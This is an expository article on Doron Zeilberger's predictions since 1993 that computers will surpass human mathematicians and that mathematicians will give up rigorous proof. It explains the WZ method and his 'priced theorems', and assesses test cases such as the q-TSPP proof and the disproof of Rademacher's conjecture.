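# Doron Zeilberger's predictions that computers will overtake human mathematicians

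## Zeilberger, his computer co-author and what he predicted from 1993 to 2026

Doron Zeilberger is an Israeli-American mathematician at Rutgers University in New Jersey. He works in combinatorics, the study of counting and arranging finite collections of things, and since 1993 he has argued that computers will take mathematics over from people. That claim combines two forecasts, that machines will surpass human mathematicians and that mathematicians will give up rigorous proof, in which every step follows by logic from accepted axioms or earlier theorems. Either could come true without the other, since a machine could outdo every human at mathematics and still write complete proofs, and people could lower their standards without any machine being better than they are. Zeilberger rarely separates the two, so readers have to work out which one each prediction concerns.

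Zeilberger forecasts the end of rigorous proof, but he made his name largely by producing rigorous proofs. According to the *Curriculum Vitae of Doron Zeilberger* (2026), he earned his doctorate from the Weizmann Institute in Israel in 1976, held posts at Drexel and Temple universities, and has held a named chair at Rutgers since 2001. In 1998 he and Herbert Wilf shared the American Mathematical Society's Steele Prize for "seminal contributions to research". Their best-known joint work is the WZ method, by which a computer proves identities between certain kinds of sums.

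Many of Zeilberger's papers list a computer, Shalosh B. Ekhad, as co-author. The name is Hebrew for "three B one", after the AT&T 3B1, the first machine to carry it. According to Quanta Magazine's *In Computers We Trust?* (2013), it refers to whatever hardware Zeilberger uses, from an office Dell to a supercomputer in Austria. "The soul is the software," he told the magazine. He began listing Ekhad in the late 1980s to make the point that "computers should get credit where credit is due". In 1990 a combinatorics journal printed a very short proof of a classical identity, Dixon's theorem, with Ekhad as sole author. *How to Answer Questions of the Type* (Ekhad and Zeilberger, 2024) addresses whether two heads in a row or a head followed by a tail will turn up more often in a run of coin tosses. *How to Gamble If You're In a Hurry* (Zeilberger and Ekhad, 2011) treats the co-authorship humorously,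 with a separate conclusion for each author. Zeilberger's is a tirade against traditional probability theory, and Ekhad's begins "These humans, they are so emotional!" Zeilberger writes the programs and picks the problems.

He writes this software in Maple, a computer algebra system, which manipulates symbols such as the x in a polynomial and so gives exact answers where numerical software rounds. A proof assistant, such as Lean or Coq, is software that checks every step of a proof someone has written in a formal language. Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026) describes how such a checker lets mathematicians split a problem into small pieces, solve them separately and put them back together without worrying that one is wrong. A language model is a program trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. Recent ones write proofs, in ordinary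 prose or in Lean. Zeilberger had computer algebra in mind when he made most of his forecasts.

### The 1993 essay

Zeilberger (1993) wrote *Theorems for a Price* at Temple University and published it in the *Notices* of the American Mathematical Society. He begins by describing mathematics as a religion whose first commandment is to prove everything rigorously, a belief that more or less defines a mathematician. He then predicts that by "The Day After Tomorrow" computers will have done for mathematics what the telescope did for astronomy, and there will be so many new facts to find that not everyone will care about absolute certainty. Theorists, some human and some machine, will make sense of the data and win Fields Medals alongside the experimenters. The mainstream may see those who still insist on proof as "a fringe sect of harmless eccentrics". Thirty-three years later, Cutts (2026) used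 the same comparison in *AI is turning math into a science*, writing that mathematicians had always been their own telescope and that AI was ending that.

The essay's most original idea is a transitional age between today's creed and that future. Zeilberger started from the WZ method, which can in principle settle any identity in a large class, though the computing time may become prohibitive. Suppose a cheap test makes such an identity nearly certain, and mathematicians know how to prove it fully but have not done so because of the cost. The identity is then a semi-rigorous result. If they publish it with the estimated cost of the complete proof, it becomes what Zeilberger called a priced theorem. These prices add, so if statement A costs p to prove and statement B costs q, a statement deduced from both costs p + q.

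Zeilberger's example is the abstract of an imaginary paper from about 2100. The paper shows that the Goldbach conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is "true with probability larger than 0.99999", and that "a budget of $10B" would settle it completely. The WZ method does not apply to Goldbach, since it handles sums of a special form. The example assumes some future procedure that does for statements about primes what WZ does for those sums, and Zeilberger acknowledged that he was speculating.

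In the transitional age, the prices of complete proofs add up over long chains of deduction, and mathematicians pay for only a few of the interesting ones. Zeilberger thought this age would probably end with mathematicians no longer tracking prices and moving to non-rigorous mathematics, which accepts statements on numerical or heuristic evidence, without a proof or a stated price for one. His argument assumes that certainty gets more expensive as results get more interesting, so it would lose its basis if complete proofs became cheap.

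Zeilberger lists ten identities in the essay, starting with 2 + 2 = 4 and ending with the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture on the zeros of the zeta function, which governs how the primes are spread among the whole numbers. He called the first eight trivial, because a routine calculation now proves them. He thought the last two, a celebrated theorem of twentieth-century geometry and the Riemann hypothesis, would "quite likely" seem trivial too "in two hundred years". He wrote surprisingly little about machines surpassing people, beyond giving machines a share of the medals.

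Zeilberger tried to publish by the new rules. Zeilberger (2017), in *What is Mathematics and What Should it Be?*, recalls a paper with Manuel Kauers and Christoph Koutschan whose title promised a proof of a well-known conjecture "modulo a finite amount of routine calculations". The three had a plan for the proof and good evidence that it would work, but not enough computing power to carry it out. Christian Krattenthaler, a fellow combinatorialist, objected to the title and wanted it to include the word "proposal". They refused, and the paper stayed on their websites. A year later they found a way to do the calculation on existing machines, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* accepted the complete version. Zeilberger tells this as a story about dogma, but it also shows that the calculation became feasible within a year and that the three then chose to complete the proof.

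### The forecasts in order

Zeilberger's predictions began to focus on computers a few years after the essay. *WZ Theory, Chapter II*, from 1998, describes a future in which computers become self-sufficient and do all the "serious" mathematics, while people keep the subject up as a competitive sport with rich celebrities. In March 1999 he predicted that in roughly fifty years computers would no longer need mathematicians. Colleagues protested, and six weeks later he replied that full automation might well come one day, but that this part of his prophecy had been "for dramatic effect". His aim was to get mathematicians to learn to program, and he said he had no opinion on the larger questions about artificial intelligence.

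Zeilberger still returned to the prediction, mostly in his Opinions, the numbered essays he has posted on his website since the 1990s. The index, *Opinions of Doron Zeilberger* (2025), includes obituaries, feuds with journal editors and a piece he wrote at seventeen. In many years he also posted a joke dated April 1, such as the announcement that he had proved P = NP, or the demand that the British government declassify Alan Turing's counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis. These jokes do not count as forecasts.

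Several of his serious predictions began with a grievance or a news story. Zeilberger wrote *Opinion 72* (2006) in anger after a journal rejected one of his papers for containing "no new mathematics". In *Opinion 100* (2009), he answered the physicist Roger Penrose and the computer scientist Avi Wigderson, whom he accused of believing in permanent human superiority. He wrote *Opinion 149* (2016) in response to the Go program AlphaGo's success against the champion Lee Sedol. In *Opinion 189* (2024), he complained that a special journal issue on computers and mathematics had ignored him. He also made forecasts in *Opinion 97* (2009), on how to write papers; *Opinion 141* (2015), on why evolution left people bad at logic; and *Opinion 196* (2026), a response to a *New York Times* article.

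| Date | Where | What Zeilberger forecast | Concerns | Implied deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | *Theorems for a Price* | A priced Goldbach theorem; the Riemann hypothesis seems trivial "in two hundred years" | Proof | About 2100; 2193 |
| 1998 | *WZ Theory, Chapter II* | Computers do all the "serious" mathematics | Machines | None |
| March 1999 | Post on his website | Computers stop needing mathematicians in roughly fifty years | Machines | About 2049 |
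| April 1999 | Follow-up post | Full automation was a prophecy "for dramatic effect" | Machines | Withdrawn in part |
| June 2006 | *Opinion 72* | People will "sooner or later" write programs that prove the Riemann hypothesis and Goldbach's conjecture | Machines | None |
| March 2009 | *Opinion 97* | Humans still do the programming "for the next fifty years" | Machines | 2059 |
| June 2009 | *Opinion 100* | Computers "completely surpass humans" in mathematics within two hundred years | Machines | 2209 |
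| February 2013 | Quanta Magazine interview | Computers easily do most of what humans do, "in 20 or 30 years" | Machines | 2033 to 2043 |
| February 2015 | *Opinion 141* | All of mathematics can safely drop fully rigorous proof "in at most fifty years" | Proof | 2065 |
| March 2016 | *Opinion 149* | Machines need humans for fifty more years, "but perhaps much sooner" they manage alone | Machines | 2066 or earlier |
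| April 2017 | *What is Mathematics and What Should it Be?* | "Very soon", in at most fifty years, mathematics is what machine mathematicians do | Machines | 2067 |
| June 2024 | *Opinion 189* | Mathematics is very different in fifty years; worries about proof are "laughable in 100 years" | Both | 2074; 2124 |
| June 2026 | *Opinion 196* | "Very soon" humans do mathematics only for fun, except some fifty professional "grandmasters" | Machines | None |

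Zeilberger set his deadline for machines fifty years ahead in 1999, 2009, 2016 and 2017, so the date moved from 2049 to 2067. In June 2009, less than three months after one of these predictions, he gave a figure of two hundred years. Both figures could be right, since computers might stop needing human programmers long before they surpass people completely, but the difference suggests that he was using round numbers to mean "a long time". He gave no calculation for any of these figures. In *Opinion 100* he admitted that he had no proof that machines would win, and claimed only that the supposed proofs that they could not were all flawed. By June 2026 he had dropped the fifty-year figure and said only "very soon".

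His forecast about proof has softened. In 2015 he wrote flatly that mathematicians would abandon their insistence on rigor. In August 2024, after the philosopher Silvia De Toffoli published a rebuttal, he added a note to *Opinion 189* conceding that she was right, "unfortunately", about tomorrow. His own vision would have to wait for the day after tomorrow, which is where the 1993 essay had put it. *Opinion 196* still asserts that deep mathematical knowledge will only ever be probable, but Zeilberger writes there that he hopes, rather than predicts, that computers will be wiser than people and lose the obsession with certainty.

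### The argument from checkers, chess and Go

*Opinion 149* opens with a failed prediction by the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who said in 1964 that a machine might one day beat the world champion at checkers, but never at chess. IBM's Deep Blue proved him wrong in 1997. People who wanted something reserved for humans then turned to Go, until AlphaGo's victory in March 2016. Zeilberger argued that mathematics was the last such field and that computers would overtake humans there too, though he acknowledged that they had not done so yet. Computers had helped to prove the Four Color Theorem and the Kepler conjecture on the densest packing of spheres, but people had supplied the ideas and designed the programs. He predicted that machines would eventually work alone and produce mathematics deeper and more beautiful than any human's. Humans would still compete with one another, as chess players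 do, and would do better for having practised against computers.

This induction is a decent guide to the direction of progress but a poor one to its timing. In the 1950s, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, had already predicted that computers would reach four milestones within a decade, including winning the world chess title and proving an important new theorem, according to Boston Review. The chess milestone took almost forty years.

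The comparison with Go is shakier. Go has fixed rules and a winner, so a program can play itself millions of times and learn from the results. Proving a statement that somebody has already written down is much like this, especially when a proof assistant can check the proof. But mathematicians also decide which statements are worth writing down, and that part of their work is not like Go. *The fall of the theorem economy*, by the mathematician David Bessis, describes a theorem of his own that he knew was true as soon as he thought of it, and whose proof he expected to be long but straightforward. The hard part was sensing that some such theorem should exist and finding a framework in which he could express it. In the summer of 2026, when AI systems were already disproving old conjectures, The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* quoted Noam Brown of OpenAI conceding that his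 company's model was not building new branches of mathematics.

Jordan Ellenberg, a number theorist at Wisconsin, had gone further in the 2013 Quanta Magazine article. If computers could prove every theorem now known, he said, people would find other things that computers can't solve, "and that would become 'mathematics.'" This argument is too easy, because if mathematics means whatever computers cannot yet do, computers can never overtake humans at it.

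Zeilberger's answer is that pure mathematics is already a game, whether or not mathematicians call it one, and that they compete to set records in it. His example is the $10,000 prize that Paul Erdős promised, and Ron Graham paid, for a better lower bound on the largest gaps between primes. James Maynard and a team of four won it independently. Zeilberger admired the feat and compared it to taking a second off the record for the mile, which a slow car can easily beat, because the new bound is still far below what heuristic arguments indicate. In *What is Mathematics and What Should it Be?* he applied the idea to older problems, describing trisecting an angle with ruler and compass, and solving the general fifth-degree equation with roots and arithmetic, as artificial puzzles about which positions a player can reach by legal moves.

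This has some merit, since careers and prizes in mathematics depend on proofs. But the reply weakens his case more than he admits. If pure mathematics is a game, rigorous proofs are its winning moves, and the history of chess and Go is a reason to expect machines to produce more of them, but not to expect anyone to stop requiring rigor. The mathematics Zeilberger would prefer, an empirical science of mathematical truth, has no fixed rules and no winner, so the record of board games is poor evidence about who will be best at it. He also concedes in the same essay that the "stupid" question about fifth-degree equations led to group theory, and no chess match has produced a new kind of algebra.

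He made a better argument in *Opinion 100*, one that does not depend on mathematics being a game. Wigderson likes to describe the P versus NP problem, which asks whether a computer can quickly find every solution that it can quickly check, as asking whether creativity can be automated. On that view, a computer might verify Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but only someone like Wiles could find it. Zeilberger agreed that checking is probably easier than finding, but he saw no connection between that and whether creativity can be automated. He argued that Wiles works by heuristics, which are nearly algorithms, and that computers can learn them. Problems that are out of reach for machines in general are out of reach for people too. In a talk abstract from the same year, *Computerized Mathematics From Number Crunching, through Symbol Crunching, to Idea Crunching* (2009), he granted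 that computers could still learn something from humans about idea crunching. Choosing good questions would presumably be one more heuristic to teach them. That may be right, but he was claiming only that it is possible, and he gave no date.

### Which forecasts can be scored

Scoring a forecast requires a date that has passed or an event anyone can recognize. None of Zeilberger's dates has passed; the earliest is 2033, the start of the range he gave Quanta Magazine.

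*Opinion 72*'s prediction about the Riemann hypothesis came true in November 2026, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's language model Claude proved it. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a remark that only a week earlier forecasters had still expected a proof in 2035. Zeilberger was wrong about the method, because he thought people would find a proof through the experience of extending programs like WILFPLUS, a Maple package by his former student Vince Vatter that solves counting problems. His 1993 guess remains open, because one proof does not make the hypothesis trivial in his sense, a matter of routine calculation.

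The forecasts of 2013 and 2016 could come true early, and there is evidence of progress towards both. Goldberg (2026), an Oxford computer scientist who had not expected this progress, judged in *Mathematics and AI* in September that AI was already better than most mathematicians at solving some major problems. This falls short of the 2013 forecast, which covered most of what mathematicians do. It also falls short of the 2016 forecast that computers would manage on their own, because a person still has to give the system the problem.

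*Opinion 196* gives no date for its prediction that fifty professionals will remain, but anyone can compare that number with university payrolls in a given year. The forecasts about proof run to 2065 and beyond. Until then, readers can check only whether mathematicians since 1993 have moved toward accepting less than complete proof or toward demanding more of it.

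## How a computer proves an identity and puts a price on certainty

How far mathematicians might move away from complete proof depends partly on its cost. Zeilberger took his idea of cost from the WZ method, which he and Wilf published in 1990. The method proves identities (statements that two expressions are always equal) in which one side is a sum of hypergeometric terms. An expression F(n,k) is a hypergeometric term if raising n or k by one multiplies it by a rational function (one polynomial divided by another). For example, the binomial coefficient C(n,k), the number of ways to choose k things from n, is a hypergeometric term. Raising k by one multiplies it by (n−k)/(k+1).

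Combinatorics is full of such sums, and for a long time people proved each identity with its own trick. In *A=B*, Petkovšek, Wilf and Zeilberger (1997) trace the mechanical approach to Sister Mary Celine Fasenmyer's 1945 dissertation. She found a routine way to derive recurrences, rules that give each value of a sum from earlier ones. In 1982, Zeilberger noticed that her recurrences could also be used to prove identities.

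### One rational function as a proof

The WZ method has four steps.

1. Divide the identity through by its right side, so that it now states that the sum of F(n,k) over all whole numbers k equals 1.
2. Find a rational function R(n,k) that makes the following equation true for all n and k, where G(n,k) stands for R(n,k)F(n,k): the change in F as n goes up by one, F(n+1,k) − F(n,k), equals the change in G as k goes up by one, G(n,k+1) − G(n,k).
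3. Add up that equation over all k. On the right, every value of G appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so everything cancels, provided that G dies away for large positive and negative k. The left side is the sum for n+1 minus the sum for n, so the sum is the same for every n.
4. Check that the sum is 1 at one starting value, usually n = 0.

Only R changes from one identity to the next, so R is the proof certificate: anyone who has it can reconstruct the rest.

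Take the fact that the binomial coefficients C(n,0), C(n,1), ..., C(n,n) add up to 2^n. Here F(n,k) = C(n,k)/2^n, and the certificate is R(n,k) = −k/(2(n+1−k)), which makes G(n,k) equal to −C(n,k−1)/2^(n+1). To check the equation in step 2, divide both sides by F(n,k). On the left, F(n+1,k)/F(n,k) is (n+1)/(2(n+1−k)), and subtracting 1 leaves

(2k − n − 1) / (2(n+1−k)).

On the right side, G(n,k+1)/F(n,k) is −1/2 and G(n,k)/F(n,k) is R, so the difference is −1/2 + k/(2(n+1−k)), which simplifies to the same fraction. At n = 4 and k = 2, both sides are −1/6. Dividing by F is valid only for k from 0 to n, where F is not zero. At k = n+1, both sides of the original equation equal 1/2^(n+1), and for k below 0 or above n+1, both are zero. At n = 0, the sum has the single term C(0,0) = 1, which completes the proof.

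The cancellation is easy to see in numbers. For n = 4, with everything multiplied by 32 to clear the fractions:

| k | F(4,k) | F(5,k) | F(5,k) − F(4,k) | G(4,k) | G(4,k+1) − G(4,k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | 8 | 5 | −3 | −1 | −3 |
| 2 | 12 | 10 | −2 | −4 | −2 |
| 3 | 8 | 10 | 2 | −6 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 | −4 | 3 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Total | 32 | 32 | 0 | | 0 |

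Nobody needs a computer for this identity, since both sides count the subsets of a set of n things. Dixon's identity is harder. It states that the sum over k of (−1)^k C(n+b,n+k) C(n+c,c+k) C(b+c,b+k) equals (n+b+c)!/(n! b! c!), and its certificate is

R(n,k) = −(b+k)(c+k) / (2(n+1−k)(n+b+c+1)).

Ekhad's *A very short proof of Dixon's theorem* (1990) needs only high-school algebra. Mikić's *A Proof of Dixon's Identity* (2016) lists it alongside short human proofs that use more advanced tools, such as Laurent series.

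To find R, the computer treats n as fixed and applies an algorithm that Bill Gosper published in 1978 to F(n+1,k) − F(n,k). The algorithm either finds a suitable G or proves that no hypergeometric G exists. No theorem guarantees success, but Petkovšek and colleagues report that the method worked for all but a handful of the hundreds of identities people had tried. If it fails and the terms consist of factorials, powers and polynomials of a standard kind, there is always a longer equation with several successive values of n on the left. That equation gives a recurrence for the sum, which still settles the identity. *WZ Theory, Chapter II* points out that a sceptic can check the certificate by hand, so no one has to trust the program.

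### Where the price comes from

The search for R comes down to solving linear equations. In the 2^n example, the equation in step 2 forces R to have the form (a + bk)/(n+1−k), where a and b do not depend on k. Substituting this and comparing the coefficients of k², k and 1 gives three equations:

−2b = 1

−2a + (n−1)b = (1−n)/2

na + (n+1)b = −(n+1)/2

The first two equations give a = 0 and b = −1/2, which also satisfy the third. Three equations in two unknowns usually have no solution, so the agreement is a sign that the identity is true.

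For sums over several indices, the system can be enormous, and its coefficients contain n and perhaps other parameters. Solving it with n as a symbol means multiplying polynomials that keep growing. Substituting a number for n leaves only ordinary arithmetic, which is much faster. In the 1993 essay, Zeilberger therefore proposed solving the system for only a few numerical values. He argued that a random system with more equations than unknowns is unlikely to have a solution, so if the numerical systems all have one, the identity is almost certainly true. He thought paying for more certainty was "a waste of money" unless the identity was known to imply the Riemann hypothesis.

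The essay gives only this argument, which is loose because a system that comes from an identity is not random. Standard algebra gives a proper bound. If the system has no solution when n is left as a symbol, then some determinant formed from the coefficients and right-hand sides is a nonzero polynomial in n. The system can have a solution at a particular value of n only if this determinant is zero there. A nonzero polynomial of degree D has at most D roots, so at most D values of n can make the system look solvable when in general it is not.

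Suppose someone falsely claims that the binomial coefficients add up to 3^n. The same steps lead to three equations in a and b, but this time the determinant is (n+1)(n+2)/3. It has degree 2 and is zero only at n = −1 and n = −2, so evaluating it at any n from 0 upwards shows that the claim is false.

Computing a large determinant is laborious, but its size limits its degree. If it has 100 rows and 100 columns, and its entries are polynomials in n of degree at most 10, then its degree is at most D = 1,000. Suppose n is drawn at random from a set of S = 1,000,000 values. At most 1,000 of them can give a wrong result, so the chance of error is at most D/S, or one in a thousand. Two independent draws reduce that bound to one in a million, which is better than the 0.99999 probability that Zeilberger imagined for Goldbach's conjecture. These probabilities apply to the random draws, since the identity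 itself is either true or false.

Solving the system at 1,001 distinct values gives a full proof, because a nonzero polynomial of degree 1,000 cannot vanish at all of them. The exceptions are any values of n at which the general solution has a zero denominator, which need a separate check. Petkovšek and colleagues give an example of a similar problem, the recurrence (n−100)f(n) − nf(n−1) + 100f(n−2) = 0. To show that f(n) is always 1, one has to check values up to n = 100, because the coefficient of f(n) vanishes at n = 100 and the earlier values no longer determine f(100).

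In this example, near-certainty takes two numerical solutions, while proof takes about a thousand, which many computers could share. The saving is real but hardly a reason to give up on proof. The gap is much wider when the identity has more parameters. The bound D/S still holds if D is the total degree and each parameter gets its own random value, so two or three draws are still enough for near-certainty. But a complete proof by substitution needs a grid of values. With three variables, each of degree up to 1,000, the grid has 1,001³ points, about a billion.

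Checking finitely many examples can prove some identities in general. Petkovšek and colleagues prove the formula for the sum of the first n cubes by checking n = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, which suffices because both sides are polynomials of degree 4. They also prove that the angle bisectors of every triangle meet in a point by checking 64 triangles. For hypergeometric sums, too, some finite number of checks is always enough. Lily Yen showed in her 1993 dissertation how to calculate such a number in advance, but it was far too large to be practical. For a related class of identities, with an extra variable q, she later reduced the computation needed by proving a much lower bound, without relying on a faster computer. Checking 2,358 values is enough to prove one famous case.

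### What happens when prices add up

Zeilberger's p + q rule for adding prices overstates the total cost when statements A and B depend on the same unproved lemma. Suppose A costs $3 million and B costs $4 million, and $2 million of each price is for proving the lemma. The rule gives $7 million, but the true cost is $5 million because the lemma only has to be proved once. In a long chain of deductions, the same lemma might come up hundreds of times, and the stated price could become far too high. Mathematicians could avoid this by listing the unproved statements behind each theorem, with their prices, and counting each statement once.

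Error probabilities also accumulate, and the essay gives no rule for combining them. Suppose the test for each identity passes a false one with probability at most 1 in 100,000, which matches Zeilberger's 0.99999. If a theorem uses two such identities, the probability that a test has passed a false one is at most 2 in 100,000. With 1,000 identities the bound is 1 in 100, and with 100,000 it is 1, which guarantees nothing. One false identity could undermine everything people had deduced from it, and a price in dollars does not show that risk.

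For identities, this is easy to fix. If D/S is one in a thousand, four draws reduce each test's chance of error to at most one in a trillion, and the chance of any error in 100,000 tests is then at most one in ten million. A priced theorem should therefore also come with an error bound, which mathematicians could make very small with little extra computation.

The price is only an estimate based on the methods known at the time. The proof in Zeilberger's paper with Kauers and Koutschan went from unaffordable to finished in about a year. A price based on several older papers might be higher than anyone would pay today.

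### From identities to Goldbach

The quick test works because a false identity of this kind fails almost everywhere. Nobody knows anything similar about Goldbach's conjecture. It could fail at a single enormous even number, which random draws would almost certainly miss. Checking more even numbers may well make people more confident, but no theorem turns the number of successes into a probability of 0.99999. The imaginary price of $10 billion has no basis either, because estimating the cost requires a procedure that is sure to finish, and nobody has a comparable one for Goldbach.

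MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, interprets a probability for Goldbach's conjecture as the fair odds for a bet by someone with limited computing power. Such odds make sense only across a class of questions, because the best answer to a single question is just the truth. People can reasonably choose different classes and arrive at different odds, so the figure would be partly subjective. Kurt Gödel had met a similar difficulty with a conjecture about the digits of pi. He thought its probability approaches 1 as people verify more cases. The logician George Boolos wondered how many cases it would take to exceed 0.999, or whether that question made sense at all. For the WZ equations, the degree of a polynomial determines how many cases are needed.

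In the essay Zeilberger speculated that other parts of mathematics would acquire certificates, perhaps very long ones, which people could test with little computation by using random values. He saw a vague resemblance to transparent proofs, which computer scientists had recently invented. A transparent proof is a complete proof rewritten so that a checker who reads a few random places will very probably catch any error. Somebody must already have the complete proof to rewrite it, so the technique reduces the work of checking a proof but not the work of finding one, which Goldbach's price would have to cover.

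Even for identities, no procedure can cover every case. Petkovšek and colleagues cite Richardson's 1968 theorem that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary expression is always zero when expressions can be built from x, the rational numbers, pi and the logarithm of 2, using addition, multiplication, sine, the exponential function and absolute value. They also quote the combinatorialist David Bressoud's view that the "all-purpose proof machine may be dead, but tightly targeted machines are thriving."

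Mathematicians have continued to develop algorithms for specific kinds of problems. Salvy's *Automatic Proofs of Identities* describes algorithms that go beyond hypergeometric terms and can prove, for example, an identity that Abel found in 1826. In *Finding congruences with the WZ method*, Feng and Hou (2025) proved that certain sums of p terms are zero modulo p for every prime p above 2, partly confirming conjectures by Sun. Their theorems concern primes, as Goldbach's conjecture does, but are still about sums of hypergeometric terms.

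In *Why Semi-Rigorous Proofs are at least as good as so-called Rigorous Proofs*, Zeilberger (2009) called a proof semi-rigorous only if it was certain that enough computing power would complete it, so a probable Goldbach theorem would not qualify today. In *Opinion 94*, though, he listed Goldbach's conjecture, the Riemann hypothesis and P versus NP among the problems that people had a reasonable chance of seeing proved in their lifetimes only if they relaxed their standards. He was extending to all of mathematics a trade-off between certainty and cost that he had worked out for identities, and that extension remains a conjecture.

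## Objections to near-certainty and the case for computer-checked proof

George Andrews, a combinatorialist at Penn State, asked for evidence in 1994. In his reply to the 1993 essay, *The Death of Proof? Semi-Rigorous Mathematics? You've Got to Be Kidding!*, he called the WZ method a "godsend" but found "not one scintilla of evidence" in Zeilberger's work that mathematicians were about to give up rigor. To change his mind, Zeilberger would have to produce identities that his computer had discovered, that mattered to mathematics outside the study of identities, and that were too complicated for his algorithm to prove. (Penn State's website lists the essay and the reply as one article by both men, as if Zeilberger had helped to write an attack on himself. The abstract there is Andrews's alone.)

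It was reasonable to ask this, because near-certainty is unnecessary when a computer can prove a result outright. Zeilberger later admitted that in 1993 he had no natural examples of results that a computer could not fully prove.

Andrews also gave an example of a fact that a computer had found but that people had to explain. The series 4(1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + ...) approaches pi very slowly. Its first 500,000 terms add up to the first number below, and the second is pi:

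3.141590653589793240462643383269

3.141592653589793238462643383279

The sum is wrong in the sixth decimal place, but most of the later digits are right. Jonathan Borwein, Peter Borwein and Karl Dilcher explained why in 1989. In *Opinion 10* (1996), Zeilberger reported that Gert Almkvist had sent him a single line of Maple that does essentially the same job in under a second. It produces a formula for the error. After n/2 terms, when n/2 is even, the sum falls short of pi by 2/n − 2/n³ + 10/n⁵ and so on. With n = 1,000,000, these corrections change the 6th, 18th and 29th decimal places and leave most of the digits in between unchanged.

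Zeilberger concluded that computers are as good at explaining facts as at discovering them. This counters Andrews's example, though Almkvist still had to think of asking for the formula. It does not support the case for near-certainty, because Maple's answer was exact.

### A plane partition conjecture for ten million dollars

A better test came in 2008. A plane partition is a pile of unit cubes pushed into the corner of a room, with columns that never get taller moving away from the corner. It is totally symmetric if swapping the three directions in any way leaves it unchanged. In 1995 John Stembridge proved a formula for the number of totally symmetric plane partitions that fit in a box of side n. For n = 2, the formula gives 2/1 × 3/2 × 4/3 × 5/4 = 5.

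Around 1983, Andrews and David Robbins had independently conjectured a more detailed formula that counts the piles of each size. Size here means the number of orbits, which are sets of cubes that the symmetries carry into one another. The formula replaces each whole number m in the fractions with 1 − q^m. For n = 2 the product becomes 1 + q + q² + q³ + q⁴, so there is one pile for each number of orbits from 0 to 4. Combinatorialists call this the q-TSPP conjecture, and by 2008 it was the last open problem on a well-known list about plane partitions.

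Kauers, Koutschan and Zeilberger (2008), in *A Proof of George Andrews' and Dave Robbins' q-TSPP Conjecture*, started from a theorem of Soichi Okada, who had reduced the problem to evaluating the determinant of a certain n by n table for every n. Their plan was to find a certificate, which here is a list of n expressions B(n,1), ..., B(n,n) for each n, with three properties:

- The last expression, B(n,n), is 1.
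- Multiplying the list term by term with any row of the table except the last, and adding up, gives 0.
- Doing the same with the last row gives the predicted determinant for n divided by the predicted determinant for n − 1.

If all three hold for every n, each determinant is the right multiple of the one before, and the conjecture follows by induction.

They found the certificate by informed guessing. They calculated its values for n up to 35, then looked for a recurrence that fitted them by solving a linear system with 440 unknowns. The system had a solution even though it had far more equations than it needed. At q = 2 and modulo a large prime, the recurrence also gave the right values for n = 36 to 200, which they had not used to find it. The integers in its coefficients were no larger than 43, whereas an accidental fit would almost certainly have contained much larger ones. They wrote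 that they had "not the slightest doubt" that it was correct.

They had not proved that the certificate had the second and third properties for every n. They had checked cases up to n = 30 with q left as a symbol, and up to n = 100 with numbers in place of q. They thought that fewer than 400 cases would probably be enough for a proof but could not calculate the number. They offered to fill in the details for $10 million and said the reader could otherwise wait twenty years for better computers. The price was more a joke than an estimate, since they did not know how large the calculation was.

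The proof took eighteen months. In June 2009, *Eliminating Human Insight* (Koutschan 2009) gave a complete computer proof of the easier case q = 1, Stembridge's theorem. Zeilberger paid Koutschan $300 for it, according to Kauers and colleagues' web page for the 2008 paper. Koutschan, Kauers and Zeilberger proved the full result in February 2010, in *Proof of George Andrews's and David Robbins's q-TSPP Conjecture* (2010). Their files run to 7 gigabytes, which they estimated would take about 2.5 tons of paper to print. According to their web page for the proof, the calculation had looked likely to take a future computer fifty years, but Koutschan's tricks cut it to a couple of weeks on an ordinary one.

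The proof also showed that checking n = 1 to 12 was enough for the property involving the last row. The three had already checked up to 30 in the 2008 paper, but they lacked the recurrence that shows why twelve cases are enough, and checking more cases would not have supplied it.

So the q-TSPP conjecture met one of Andrews's conditions only for a while, because the algorithm could not prove it in 2008 but could in 2010. People, including Andrews, had discovered the formula, though the computer found the certificate. Andrews also handled the finished proof as an editor for the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In *Doron Zeilberger's March 2, 2011 Email message*, Zeilberger conceded that neither Andrews nor the journal would have published the semi-rigorous version under any title.

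### A disproof that three journals rejected

The other case comes closer to what Andrews asked for. A partition of a number is a way of writing it as a sum of positive whole numbers, ignoring order. The fraction 1/((1−x)(1−x²)...(1−x^N)), expanded in powers of x, counts the partitions with at most N parts. It can be split into a sum of simpler fractions. For N = 2, these are −1/4 divided by (x−1), 1/2 divided by (x−1)², and 1/4 divided by (x+1). In a book published in 1973, after his death, the leading number theorist Hans Rademacher conjectured that each of these coefficients approaches a fixed value as N grows, and he gave a formula for that value. The coefficient of 1/(x−1) is −1 for N = 1, −1/4 for N = 2 and −17/72 for N = 3. According to his formula, it should approach about −0.2929.

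Rademacher had calculated these coefficients only up to N = 5, and Andrews extended one list to N = 8 in 2003. Sills and Zeilberger (2011), in *Rademacher's infinite partial fraction conjecture is (almost certainly) false*, found a fast recurrence and calculated the coefficients up to N = 1,000. At N = 25 the coefficient is within 0.000032 of the predicted limit. After that it swings up and down with a period of about 32, and each peak is eventually about eight times as high as the one before.

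In *Opinion 121* (2012), Zeilberger described the attempts to publish this paper. Andrews, who handled it for the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, rejected it as "only experimental". *Mathematics of Computation* found it "only computational". Even *Experimental Mathematics* replied that it did not "ring with enduring significance". The paper eventually appeared in the *Journal of Difference Equations and Applications*.

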